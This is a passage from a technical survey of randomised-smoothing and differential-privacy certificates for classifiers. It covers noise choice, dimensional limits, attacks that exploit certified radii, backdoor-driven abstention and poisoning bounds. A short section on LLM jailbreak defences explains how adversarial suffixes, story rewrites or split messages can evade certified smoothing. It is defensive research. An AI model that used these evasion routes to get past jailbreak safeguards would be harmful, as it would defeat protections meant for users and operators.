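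Without noise, the large classifier reaches 88.6%, so smoothing lowers its accuracy by about 6 points at σ = 0.25 and almost 29 at σ = 1. Large radii need noise close to the higher level. With 100,000 copies, a radius of 3 requires σ of at least 0.79 and a nearly unanimous vote.

Some of this loss may be recoverable. Training on the denoiser's worst errors brought accuracy at σ = 1 to 68%, though on only 100 images. The rest is permanent because no denoiser can restore details that the noise has erased. When several labels fit what is left, the votes will split. None of these experiments measures how close current models are to that limit.

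Part of the accuracy loss comes from robustness itself rather than from the noise. If two images with different labels lie a distance D apart, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust beyond D/2 at both. Adversarially trained networks, which use no smoothing, also tend to lose accuracy on unperturbed images as they become more robust.

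## Which other kinds of change can smoothing certify?

Gaussian noise certifies changes of small Euclidean length. A sticker, a rotation or a replaced word isn't small in that sense, so certifying it takes a different kind of noise. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, show that the worst-classifier argument works for any noise with a density. The worst classifier still gives the wrong label to the noisy copies that the attack makes relatively more likely, and the certifier checks the most damaging change the attacker may make. But the region that gets the wrong label is a half-space only for Gaussian noise. With most other noise its shape is hard to work with, and researchers used to need a new proof for each distribution. Yang and colleagues often avoid this by bounding only how fast the wrong label's share of the vote can grow per unit of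 distance. If that rate is at most G(p) when the share is p, the predicted label can't change within a radius equal to the integral of 1/G(p) from 1 − p_A to one half.

### Noise for ℓ1 changes

Laplace noise was the obvious candidate for ℓ1, because privacy researchers already matched it to ℓ1 sensitivity. Cohen and colleagues credit the PixelDP paper with the first such guarantee. Laplace noise of scale b on each coordinate makes the image differentially private with ε = r/b and δ = 0, if images within ℓ1 distance r count as neighbours. PixelDP's robustness condition then gives

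r = (b/2) · ln(p_A/p_B).

For a vote of 99% to 1%, that is 2.30b. Applying the privacy inequality to the event "not A" does better. This event has probability 1 − p_A at x and at most e^(r/b)(1 − p_A) at x + v, which stays below one half as long as

r < b · ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

This gives 3.91b, the largest radius possible with two labels. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) credits two other groups with proving that this radius is tight. The original definition of differential privacy, with a single ε, is therefore enough for the best certificate with Laplace noise, whereas Gaussian noise needed the whole trade-off curve.

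Uniform noise between −λ and λ on each coordinate fills a cube with sides of 2λ. Moving the cube by s along one axis takes a share s/(2λ) of it outside its old position, and splitting the same ℓ1 budget over several axes never takes out more. A's vote can fall by at most that share, so the radius is

r = 2λ · (p_A − ½).

Yang and colleagues prove one formula that covers both cases. If the coordinates get independent noise with density proportional to e^(−φ(y)), where φ is convex and symmetric about zero, the tight ℓ1 radius is the value that the noise on one coordinate stays below with probability p_A. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, this gives:

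| Top-label probability | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 99.9% | 0.86 | 1.55 | 2.20 |

Laplace noise is best for nearly unanimous votes and uniform noise for votes below about 94%. In experiments, uniform noise won clearly. Yang and colleagues trained networks with each kind of noise and took the best noise level at each ℓ1 radius:

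| Dataset and noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |

A radius of 4 needs λ above 4, so the noise spans more than eight times the range from black to white. The network could still classify and certify a quarter of the ImageNet pictures at that radius. An attacker limited to this radius can switch four colour values from one end of their range to the other.

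### Fitting the noise to the attack

For ℓ1 attacks, noise with the same shape as the set of attacks is the worst of three obvious choices. In two dimensions, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond. Suppose the noise is uniform over some shape of area 1 and the attacker moves the image a short distance s along an axis. The share of the noise that moves outside the original shape is s times the shape's width at right angles to the move. That width is 1 for a square, 1.13 for a disc and 1.41 for a diamond, so the square loses least. In higher dimensions, the cube's advantage over the ball grows with the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a ball of noise loses about 1.65 times as much as a cube of the same volume.

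Yang and colleagues identify the best shape in general as the Wulff crystal, which physicists have studied since 1901 as the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy. It is a cube for ℓ1 attacks and a ball for ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a twelve-sided solid in three, but images have so many dimensions that the shape is too complicated to sample from easily.

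The theorem only covers images whose correct label has barely more than half of the vote, and it compares distributions of equal volume, but its predictions held up reasonably well in the experiments. Cube-shaped noise was best for ℓ1. For ℓ2, other ball-shaped distributions did about as well as the Gaussian but not better. Ball-shaped noise also beat cube- and diamond-shaped noise for ℓ∞, where a ball is close to the ideal shape when there are many coordinates. A much better noise than the Gaussian is therefore unlikely to be found for ℓ∞.

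### Counting changed pixels, edges and nodes

Some attackers can change only a few entries of an input, but can change them to any value. For a list of yes-or-no values, such as which members of a social network are friends, the noise can flip each value at random. Lee and colleagues derived the tight certificate for this kind of noise in 2019. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) explains that this certificate is practical to compute because the likelihood ratio takes only a few distinct values, so the certifier can sort the regions by ratio and fill them in order.

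Suppose the noise flips each value with probability 0.2 and A has 99% of the vote. If the attacker changes two values, the noisy copies that match both altered values have a total probability of 0.04 before the attack and 0.64 after it. B's 1% can therefore grow to 16 times its size, or 16%. With three changed values, the probability of matching all three grows from 0.008 to 0.512, which can be enough to give B a majority. The certificate therefore covers any two changes, regardless of the length of the list.

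Flipping works badly for sparse graphs. A network of 1,000 people with 5,000 friendships has 499,500 possible pairs, so flipping 1% of them deletes about 50 friendships and adds nearly 5,000. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore designed a version for sparse data in 2020, with separate probabilities for adding and removing edges.

Ablation hides most of the input instead of altering it. Suppose the base classifier sees k randomly chosen pixels out of d, and the attacker changes r pixels. The classifier's answer can differ only if it sees at least one of the changed pixels, which happens with probability

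Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k)/C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. A's vote can fall by at most Δ, so the label is safe if p_A − Δ is above one half. In privacy terms, the selection of pixels is (0, Δ)-differentially private. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 1,024 pixels, of which the classifier sees 75, a vote of 99% certifies any change to eight pixels. Turning eight pixels from black to white has an ℓ2 length of 4.9, far beyond the usual Gaussian certificates.

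Ablation discards a lot of information even when the attacker can change only a few entries, and those only moderately. Scholten and colleagues combine ablation with Gaussian smoothing by choosing pixels or graph nodes at random and adding noise only to those. Suppose each node is chosen with probability 0.9, the attacker controls one node, and A has 99% of the vote. In the worst case, A loses all of the 10% of copies in which the attacker's node has no noise. The Gaussian argument applied to the other copies still certifies changes of up to 2.15σ to that node, compared with 2.33σ if every node gets noise. A smaller selection probability leaves more of the graph intact but weakens the guarantee, especially against attackers who control several nodes.

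### The √d barrier

The usual ℓ∞ certificate is still the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, and √d is about 388 on ImageNet. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026, or about two thirds of one grey level on a 0–255 scale. Image files store only whole levels, so this ℓ∞ guarantee covers no altered file.

Vision researchers usually study attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 or 16 levels, according to *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020). Certifying against changes of up to 8 levels on ImageNet takes an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, that requires σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

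Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms as naturally as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2. Five papers in 2020 and 2021 gave reasons to doubt this for ℓ∞, under different assumptions.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same distribution. For a large class of such noise, they proved that the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). (The ℓp size of a change is the p-th root of the sum of its coordinates' absolute values raised to the power p. For ℓ∞, the rate is 1/√d.)

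A base classifier that uses only average brightness shows where the √d comes from. If the noise is independent across coordinates and has standard deviation σ in each, its average has standard deviation only σ/√d, but an attacker who brightens every coordinate by s moves the average by s. By Chebyshev's inequality, a classifier that thresholds this average can give class A at least 99% of the vote at x and at most half after a shift of 11σ/√d. For σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, this shift is 3.6 grey levels, so no independent noise with that standard deviation can certify a larger one from a 99% vote. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76 grey levels from the same vote.

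Hayes tried to fit the noise to the norm, using densities proportional to e^(−|y/σ|^s). These include Laplace noise at s = 1 and Gaussian noise at s = 2, and approach uniform noise as s grows. Hayes bounded the change in the vote by the KL divergence between the noise before and after the attack. For s = 4 this divergence is

‖v‖₄⁴/σ⁴ + 2.03 · ‖v‖₂²/σ²,

where ‖v‖₄ and ‖v‖₂ are the ℓ4 and ℓ2 sizes of the change. The ℓ2 term remains although the noise was chosen for ℓ4, and an ℓ4 change spread over an ImageNet picture has an ℓ2 length about 20 times its ℓ4 size. Hayes's result is weaker evidence than the others because it limits one method of proof. As Ettedgui and colleagues point out, the KL divergence makes the bound loose.

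Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. They ask what properties noise must have to preserve the label of every base classifier under attack when its top two labels differ in probability by more than g. Shifting such noise by any allowed v can change the probability of any event by at most g, which amounts to (0, g)-differential privacy. If the attacker can move the image by L in some direction, any interval of length L along that direction can hold at most a share g of the noise, so the noise must spread over a distance of roughly L/g. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget s can move the image by about s√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions. Summing the squared spreads over these directions shows that the variance per coordinate must grow in proportion to s²d.

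The bound in this theorem is loose. For a change of 8 grey levels on ImageNet and a vote of 75% to 25%, it requires a noise standard deviation of only about 0.6, while Gaussian noise needs 18. Yang and colleagues also object that large noise is only indirect evidence of failure. A classifier that averages many pixels can tolerate a lot of noise.

Their own theorem allows any noise, even noise that varies from image to image. It assumes instead that smoothing is useful, meaning that for any two images at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier can still distinguish them after the noise is added. If the certificate relies only on the probability of the correct label, the ℓ∞ radius can't shrink more slowly than 1/√d, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii can't grow with d. Gaussian noise achieves these rates up to constant factors.

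*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) extends the limits to ℓ2 for all continuous noise that is symmetric about zero. Let R be the radius of a ball that holds very slightly more than a share p_A of the noise. The certified ℓ2 radius is then below 5R/√d. Gaussian noise has length about σ√d, so its bound is roughly 5σ, which is consistent with the Gaussian radius having no d in its formula. Certifying a larger radius requires longer noise. For ℓ∞ and noise that is equally likely in every direction, the bound is 5R/d, which is 1.6 grey levels for Gaussian noise on ImageNet at σ = 0.5.

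### Ways round the barrier

Each proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and most assume that the certifier knows only how often the classifier predicts the correct label under noise. Li and colleagues avoid this assumption by also sampling from a second noise distribution. Dividing their ℓ2 radius of 0.02σ√d by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ at any image size, or about 2.6 grey levels at σ = 0.5. However, their result assumes that the classifier makes no errors in a region around the image, which sampling can't confirm.

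Yang and colleagues' usefulness condition is stricter than photographs require. Under the condition, smoothing must keep two pictures distinguishable even if they differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, because they are at ℓ∞ distance 1. Photographs that a classifier has to tell apart, such as those of a frog and a lorry, differ in thousands of pixels. Cohen and colleagues showed that if a larger picture only shows the same scene at a higher resolution, the ℓ2 radius can grow with √d, so the ℓ∞ radius needn't shrink.

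Natural images seem to lie near a surface that has far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses this by projecting the image onto a small number of directions before adding noise. Changes in the discarded directions then have no effect, so the certified region has a far larger volume. The projection helps less against an attacker who brightens the whole picture by adding s to each of its d pixel values. For photographs, the retained directions usually include average brightness, so this change keeps almost its full length of s√d.

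Adaptive Randomized Smoothing makes a related saving by masking irrelevant pixels, but the pixels it keeps are still subject to the barrier.

### Rotations and other transformations

Smoothing can easily certify against changes in brightness if the attacker can make no other change. The smoothed classifier adds the same random number to every pixel, instead of separate noise to each. The input to the proof is then a single number, the brightness shift, so d = 1. With σ = 0.1 and a vote of 99%, the usual formula certifies shifts of up to 0.23, or 59 grey levels, if no pixel value goes beyond black or white. On an ImageNet picture, a shift of 0.23 has an ℓ2 length of 90.

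In principle, the same approach works for rotation. The classifier votes over copies of the picture turned by random angles. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a vote of 99% would certify turns of up to 23 degrees. The proof requires that turning a picture by 5 degrees and then by 10 give exactly the same result as turning it by 15. Digital pictures don't satisfy this, because each rotation computes new pixel values from neighbouring old ones. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) and *TSS* (2021) both bound the resulting interpolation error and use ordinary ℓ2 smoothing to make the prediction robust to it.

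The resulting certificate covers the original picture at each angle, which forms a curve through the space of images. It doesn't cover a rotated picture that also has a few altered pixels, unless the ℓ2 part of the certificate has enough margin left to cover those changes.

### Inserting, deleting and replacing words

A text has no coordinates to add Gaussian noise to, and its length can change. Certificates for text therefore count edits, usually in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some methods assume the attacker can replace words only with listed synonyms. In 2021, Wang and colleagues used differential privacy to certify word substitutions. RanMASK hides a fixed share of the words and covers replacement with any word. None of these methods covers changes in the text's length.

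Random deletion covers all three kinds of edit. Suppose the smoothing deletes each token with probability ψ and the base classifier labels what is left. If the attacker inserts r tokens, there is a probability of ψ^r that all of them disappear again, and what is left is then a noisy copy of the original text. Similar arguments work for deletion and replacement. With p_A = 0.99 and ψ = 0.9, the bounds are:

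| The attacker | A's vote is at least | Edits certified |
|---|---|---|
| deletes r tokens | 1 − (1 − p_A)/ψ^r | 37 |
| inserts r tokens | ψ^r · p_A | 6 |
| replaces r tokens | p_A − (1 − ψ^r) | 6 |

The price is that the base classifier sees only one token in ten.

The asymmetry can help the defender, who receives the altered text and wants to know whether the original had the same label. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the certificate then has to cover the reverse of the attacker's edits. If the attacker could only insert tokens, the original is the received text with some tokens deleted, so the deletion limit applies, which is 37 in this example.

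Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones before they become unrecognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts. An insertion then changes the deletion rate as well as the text, so the formulas above no longer apply. Huang and colleagues derive a new bound for unequal rates and check it for every combination of edits. On four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, the average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most 2%.

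They also report that the number of texts inside the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this is only four or five further edits, because replacing one token already gives ten million variants.

Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning, but it is a poor measure of change in meaning. A paraphrase can change every word of a sentence. Adding "not" to "the film was good" reverses its meaning in one edit, so a certificate of radius 1 guarantees that the classifier gives both versions the same label.

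For large language models, *CluCERT* (2025) certifies predictions against synonym substitution. It first filters the text to keep its core meaning, then computes the radius on the filtered version. That radius protects the original text only if the attacker's substitutions can't change the filtered version too much.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies ablation to prompts to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. It separates the tokens that carry meaning from those that give the prompt its structure, shows the model only k of the N meaningful tokens, and labels the prompt safe or harmful by vote. By the ablation formula, if 99% of the votes agree, the certificate covers six modified tokens when the model sees 10 of 100 tokens, but only two when it sees 20.

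The defence SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers amount to a jailbreak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes its guarantee, which applies to a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that makes the model comply. Unlike a standard smoothing certificate, this guarantee assumes that changing any k characters of the suffix always disables it. If each copy then has an 80% chance of being harmless, the probability that at least half of ten copies are harmless is 99.4%.

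That assumption is about the attack, whereas the radius theorems hold for every attack within the set. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens the assumption: a suffix with k or more changed characters can still succeed with probability ε. The guarantee still requires estimating ε from known attacks, and it holds only if the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the random changes during a run. A request rewritten as a story or split over several messages has no suffix to disable, and it differs from the original request by far more than six tokens.

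## What does a valid certificate tell the person who relies on it?

Suppose that a certifier meets every condition for validity and reports that a photograph shows a stop sign, with a radius of 0.5. The operator of the system has to decide whether to act on that label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and may be closer to "security theater". Their case has four premises:

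1. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, not to the nearest error. Papers usually call it the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the current label is correct.
2. A wrong label can have a certificate.
3. An image that an attacker has already altered can have one too. Its radius may then be the distance back to the correct label.
4. An attacker who learns the radius knows where adversarial examples cannot be, and can search elsewhere.

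They conclude that a certificate alone gives no information about whether anyone has attacked the input, and that the only reliable signal is the absence of a certificate.

Their example is a random classifier that ignores its input and gives the same label 75% of the time. The standard formula certifies every image at a radius of 0.67σ (0.34 at σ = 0.5), although most of the labels are wrong, as with the classifier that labels every picture "frog". No change to an image can affect this classifier's vote, so all of its errors exist before any attack, and the example doesn't show an attack succeeding.

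### What the radius of a received image rules out

All four premises are true, but the conclusion leaves out how an operator would use a certificate. In the standard procedure described by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the system certifies the image it receives, which an attacker may have altered. It uses the label if the radius is large enough and abstains otherwise.

Let x be the untouched image and x′ the received one, with certified radius r. The distance from x to x′ is the same in both directions. If the attacker moved the image by less than r, then x lies inside the certified ball around x′, where the label is constant. The received image therefore has the label that the untouched one would have had, and the attack achieved nothing. If the label is wrong anyway, either the attacker moved the image by at least r or the classifier would have mislabelled the original too. (The usual small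 failure probability applies.)

Cullen and colleagues accept that the label is safe if the attacker's strength has a known limit. They object that the label may still be wrong and that the operator still can't tell whether someone altered the image. An operator who only needs the right label can ignore an attack that had no effect, so the second objection matters less than it seems. But the radius r is only useful when compared with an assumption about the attacker's strength, which the certificate doesn't provide.

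In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) built images that exploit this gap. Their attack searches for a change that makes the classifier give the noisy copies the same wrong label. It penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in overall colour and unequal changes to the three colour channels, but does not limit the ℓ2 size of the change. The resulting change in brightness is smooth and hard to notice, though large in ℓ2. In one case, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified the label.

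On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On ImageNet, the altered images had the smaller average radius, 0.38 compared with 0.61. A large radius is therefore not a reliable sign that an image is unaltered.

These attacks don't contradict the theorem. If x and x′ have different labels, their certified balls can't overlap, so the distance between x and x′ is at least the sum of the two radii. Changing an image with a certified radius of 0.47 into one with a wrong label and a certified radius of 0.65 therefore takes a perturbation of at least 1.12. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate remains technically correct.

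The same geometry lets an operator use a certifier to detect attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector for distance ε, which either gives the correct label or rejects the input. For example, the 2019 ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 labels 49% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. If the system accepts only labels certified at 0.5, no attack shorter than 1.0 can make it accept a wrong label for any of those images. Without the option to reject, the best classifier in the same experiments guaranteed the correct label against attacks of that size for only 37% of images.

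In exchange, the system answers correctly on only 49% of unattacked images, compared with 67% for the smoothed classifier. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a detector robust at distance ε implies a classifier robust at ε/2, although finding the classifier's answers may take an impractical amount of computation. Rejection can therefore double the distance, but no more. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

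### How often a certified label is wrong

Zargarbashi and colleagues report both the share of ImageNet images that they could certify and the share certified with the correct label. The difference is the share certified with a wrong one. The table uses unattacked images at σ = 0.5:

| Required radius | 50-layer network: certified | Of these, wrong | Denoiser and transformer: certified | Of these, wrong |
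|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 24% | 91.8% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 17% | 79.0% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 13% | 68.4% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 10% | 59.8% | 19% |

Requiring a larger radius removes some of the errors, but at a radius of 0.75 a tenth to a fifth of the certified labels are still wrong. The transformer certifies more images at every radius, but more of its certified labels are wrong. Some of the errors may be due to the set-up, since Carlini and colleagues got much higher accuracy from a similar combination at the same noise level.

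An attacker who can choose which picture to submit can use an unaltered photograph that the classifier confidently mislabels, and the certificate for that photograph will be valid.

A missing certificate is also only weak evidence of an attack. At a required radius of 0.5, the 50-layer network fails to certify 45% of ordinary images. If one input in a thousand is an attack, and every attack fails certification, only about one failure in 450 is an attack. A missing certificate is still a reason not to rely on the label.

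### When the label ought to change

The usual measure of certified accuracy assumes that every image in the ball has the same true label as the original. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on handwritten digits. They used a model, certified without smoothing, that provably keeps the correct label on 87% of test images when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. Within that limit, they altered images so that people would read them as different digits. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

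In these cases the guarantee causes the error, because it forces the model to keep the old label after the correct label has changed. Certified accuracy counts these cases as successes, so a model can improve on this measure while getting worse at classifying digits.

Certified radii for photographs are too small for this to matter yet. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, whereas smoothing certifies radii of about 1 to 3. But larger radii would eventually cause the same problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. The first has a barely visible change of ℓ2 size 24.3. The second replaces the ball with a strawberry, a change of only 23.2. Any radius large enough to include the first version would therefore also include the second.

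### Does publishing the radius help an attacker?

Publishing the radius can't invalidate the guarantee, which already allows for an attacker who knows everything about the model. But it can make attacks from outside the radius easier. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a two-stage attack.

The attack first moves the image in the direction that narrows the gap between the top two labels. No adversarial example lies within the certified radius, so each step can be longer than the radius. Once the label has changed, the attack computes the certified radius of the altered image. The classifier gives the same wrong label everywhere within that radius, so the attacker can move the image back towards the original by almost the full radius. If the altered image is 1.5 from the original and has a radius of 0.3, this gives an adversarial example about 1.2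 away. The attack then repeats this step from the new image.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this method succeeded on 91% of images, with a median change of 0.83. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded on 92%, with a median of 0.92, and took four times as long. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for the older one, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, against 82% for the older one. The medians include only successful attacks, so part of the difference between them may come from excluding harder images that the new attack missed.

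*Et Tu Certifications* recommends that systems release only the label. Hiding only the radius isn't enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can compute it. The attack still worked with an estimated noise level.

This advice protects against outsiders who can only send queries. The attackers in the smoothing experiments could also compute gradients of the vote, and someone with that much access can usually calculate the radius without the operator's help. A system that hides its radii but abstains when they are too small still reveals whether each radius was above the threshold. The operator therefore has reason to limit who sees the radius, but can still compute it.

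### Forcing the system to abstain

A system that abstains needs a fallback, such as a human reviewer, and an attacker may aim only to overload that fallback. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) gives the example of an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends every uncertified result to its staff. An attacker who hides a trigger in a popular software library could flood the reviewers and delay new apps and updates. Similarly, a sticker on a road sign could make a self-driving car hand control back to the driver.

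The average time per input is the model's time plus the abstention rate times the fallback's time. If the fallback is a person, who takes at least seconds over a decision that a model makes in milliseconds, even a modest rise in abstentions can greatly increase the average.

Lorenz and colleagues caused abstentions by adding training images with a small white square and random labels. The model couldn't learn a stable label for images with the square, so its class scores for them were too close together to certify a prediction. In one test on handwritten digits, the certified share of images with the square fell from 97.2% to 33.8%. For images without the square, the share was 97.2%, compared with 97.3% for a model trained without the attack, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the fault. With 1% poisoned data, the largest drop in their experiments was 95 percentage points.

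They tested certifiers that compute bounds layer by layer and did not test randomised smoothing. A similar backdoor could plausibly split a smoothed classifier's vote, as long as the trigger is still recognisable under the noise.

Smoothing is also open to a simpler attack that doesn't involve the training data. An attacker can move an image towards a decision boundary until its certified radius falls below the operator's threshold, but the radius can't shrink by more than the distance the image moves. The 2019 ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.5 certified 46% of images correctly at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. If the operator requires a radius of 0.5 and the attacker moves each image by less than 0.5, the 37% stay above the threshold, apart from sampling error. The attacker may be able to force an abstention on the 9% certified at 0.5 but not at 1.0, but can't force a wrong label. Guaranteeing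 an answer, and not just the absence of a new error, therefore takes a radius of 1.0, twice the threshold.

### Official guidance and use in practice

In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues (2025) list randomised smoothing as one of three resilient defences against evasion, but note that it typically certifies only a subset of inputs and lowers accuracy. They also describe resisting evasion while maintaining accuracy as an open problem.

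Most of the attacks on working systems that NIST describes change the input too much for a certificate with a small radius, such as an ℓ2 radius of 1, to cover them. One target was ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to prosecutors, a man later used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

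There is little public evidence that anyone relies on smoothing in a deployed product. Salman and colleagues applied it to commercial image-recognition services in 2020, but as an experiment by outside researchers. Zargarbashi and colleagues call it "often too expensive for deployment" because certifying each incoming image takes thousands of runs of the network. Cullen and colleagues say research on certification is at "low levels of technology readiness". They call for openly developed, audited software like OpenDP, and for comparisons of running costs to help practitioners choose between methods.

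They also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They reply that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other defences. They support this claim about behaviour mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where promises of protection can turn into advertising, and present no evidence from operators of certified models. They suggest that an organisation should treat the radius as one input to its risk assessment, alongside fixed rules, automated screening and human checks. This suggestion doesn't depend on the claim about operators.

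## Can differential privacy certify a model against poisoned training data?

The certificates so far take the trained model as given, but a poisoning attack changes the data it learns from. A spam filter that learns from its users' reports is an easy target, because anyone can report spam as harmless. A certificate against poisoning guarantees that the classifier would have given a particular test input the same label if someone had changed up to some number R of the training examples. The attacker may pick a different set of changes for every test input.

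The database is now the training set, as in ordinary differential privacy, and two training sets are neighbours if they differ in one example. Adding or removing an example counts as one change, while altering an example usually counts as two, because it amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one.

### How DP-SGD limits the effect of one example

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the network's error and moves the weights a little way against it. DP-SGD restricts what each example can contribute:

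1. Put each training example into the batch independently, with a small probability γ.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length. This step is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to each coordinate of the sum. The number z is the noise multiplier.
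5. Update the weights with the noisy sum and return to step 1.

Clipping ensures that one example moves the gradient sum by at most C, whatever an attacker puts into it. Each step is therefore a Gaussian mechanism with a known sensitivity. Random batches also reduce the privacy loss, because an example has no influence on a step that leaves it out. With an average batch of 128 from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each image takes part in about one step in 390. Composition adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. The final weights and the model's later predictions are post-processing, so the same guarantee covers them.

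### From private training to a fixed label

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used differential privacy to bound what a poisoner can achieve. The attacker tries to minimise a loss, such as the model's average distance from the labels the attacker wants. If training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, changing k examples can't reduce the attacker's expected loss below e^(−kε) times its original value. At ε = 0.5, an attacker needs to change at least five examples to cut the expected loss to a tenth.

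A nonzero δ weakens the bound. If the attacker's loss ranges from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5, then with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 the bound no longer rules out a loss of zero once the attacker changes 21 examples. Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner, which add noise to either the training objective or the finished model. The attacks worked when the attacker could alter enough examples, but they did less damage than the bound allows, either because they were too weak or because the bound is loose.

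The bound concerns an average over training runs, so it doesn't fix the label of any particular input. Voting does. Suppose we train many models on the same data with fresh randomness each time, and return the label that most of them give. The top-label probability p_A is now the share of training runs whose model answers A. By group privacy, k changed examples can multiply the combined share of all other labels by at most e^(kε), so A keeps its majority as long as

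k < ln(1/(2(1 − p_A)))/ε.

At p_A = 0.99 the right side is 3.91/ε, which allows up to seven changed examples when ε = 0.5. The formula is the same as the one for Laplace noise on an image, except that it limits the number of changed training examples instead of an ℓ1 distance.

A single privately trained model has no such certificate, because its answer still depends on the random draws made during training.

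*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies group privacy to training spread over many users' devices. In each round, some users train the shared model on their own data and send back their updates. The server clips each update, sums them and adds Gaussian noise. The unit of privacy is then a whole user, so the certificate covers k users who may falsify all their data and tamper with their updates.

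Xie and colleagues certified the predicted label and, like Ma and colleagues, a lower bound on the attacker's cost. More privacy always strengthened the bound on the cost. It strengthened the guarantee on the label only up to a point, because heavy noise splits the model's votes and leaves a smaller margin to protect. The label guarantee also tolerated fewer adversarial users when data differed more from user to user.

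### Many changed examples at once

Group privacy bounds the effect of changing several training examples by considering one change at a time and compounding the privacy losses. For DP-SGD, this bound is looser than necessary. In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) used Rényi divergences to analyse all the changes together, and reported certificates more than twice as large as earlier ones.

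*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, from May 2026, found a mistake in this analysis. The supporting theorem assumes that the whole group moves the clipped sum by at most C. Clipping guarantees this only for each example, so r examples can move the sum by rC. With ten changed examples and z = 3, the shift can be 3.3 standard deviations of the noise, but the analysis allows for only a third of one. The reported doubling is therefore unreliable.

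The corrected Rényi bound is valid but loose, because it treats every batch that contains any of the changed examples as if it contained all of them. In the CIFAR-10 setting above, only about 2.5% of batches contain any of ten given examples, and almost 99% of those contain exactly one.

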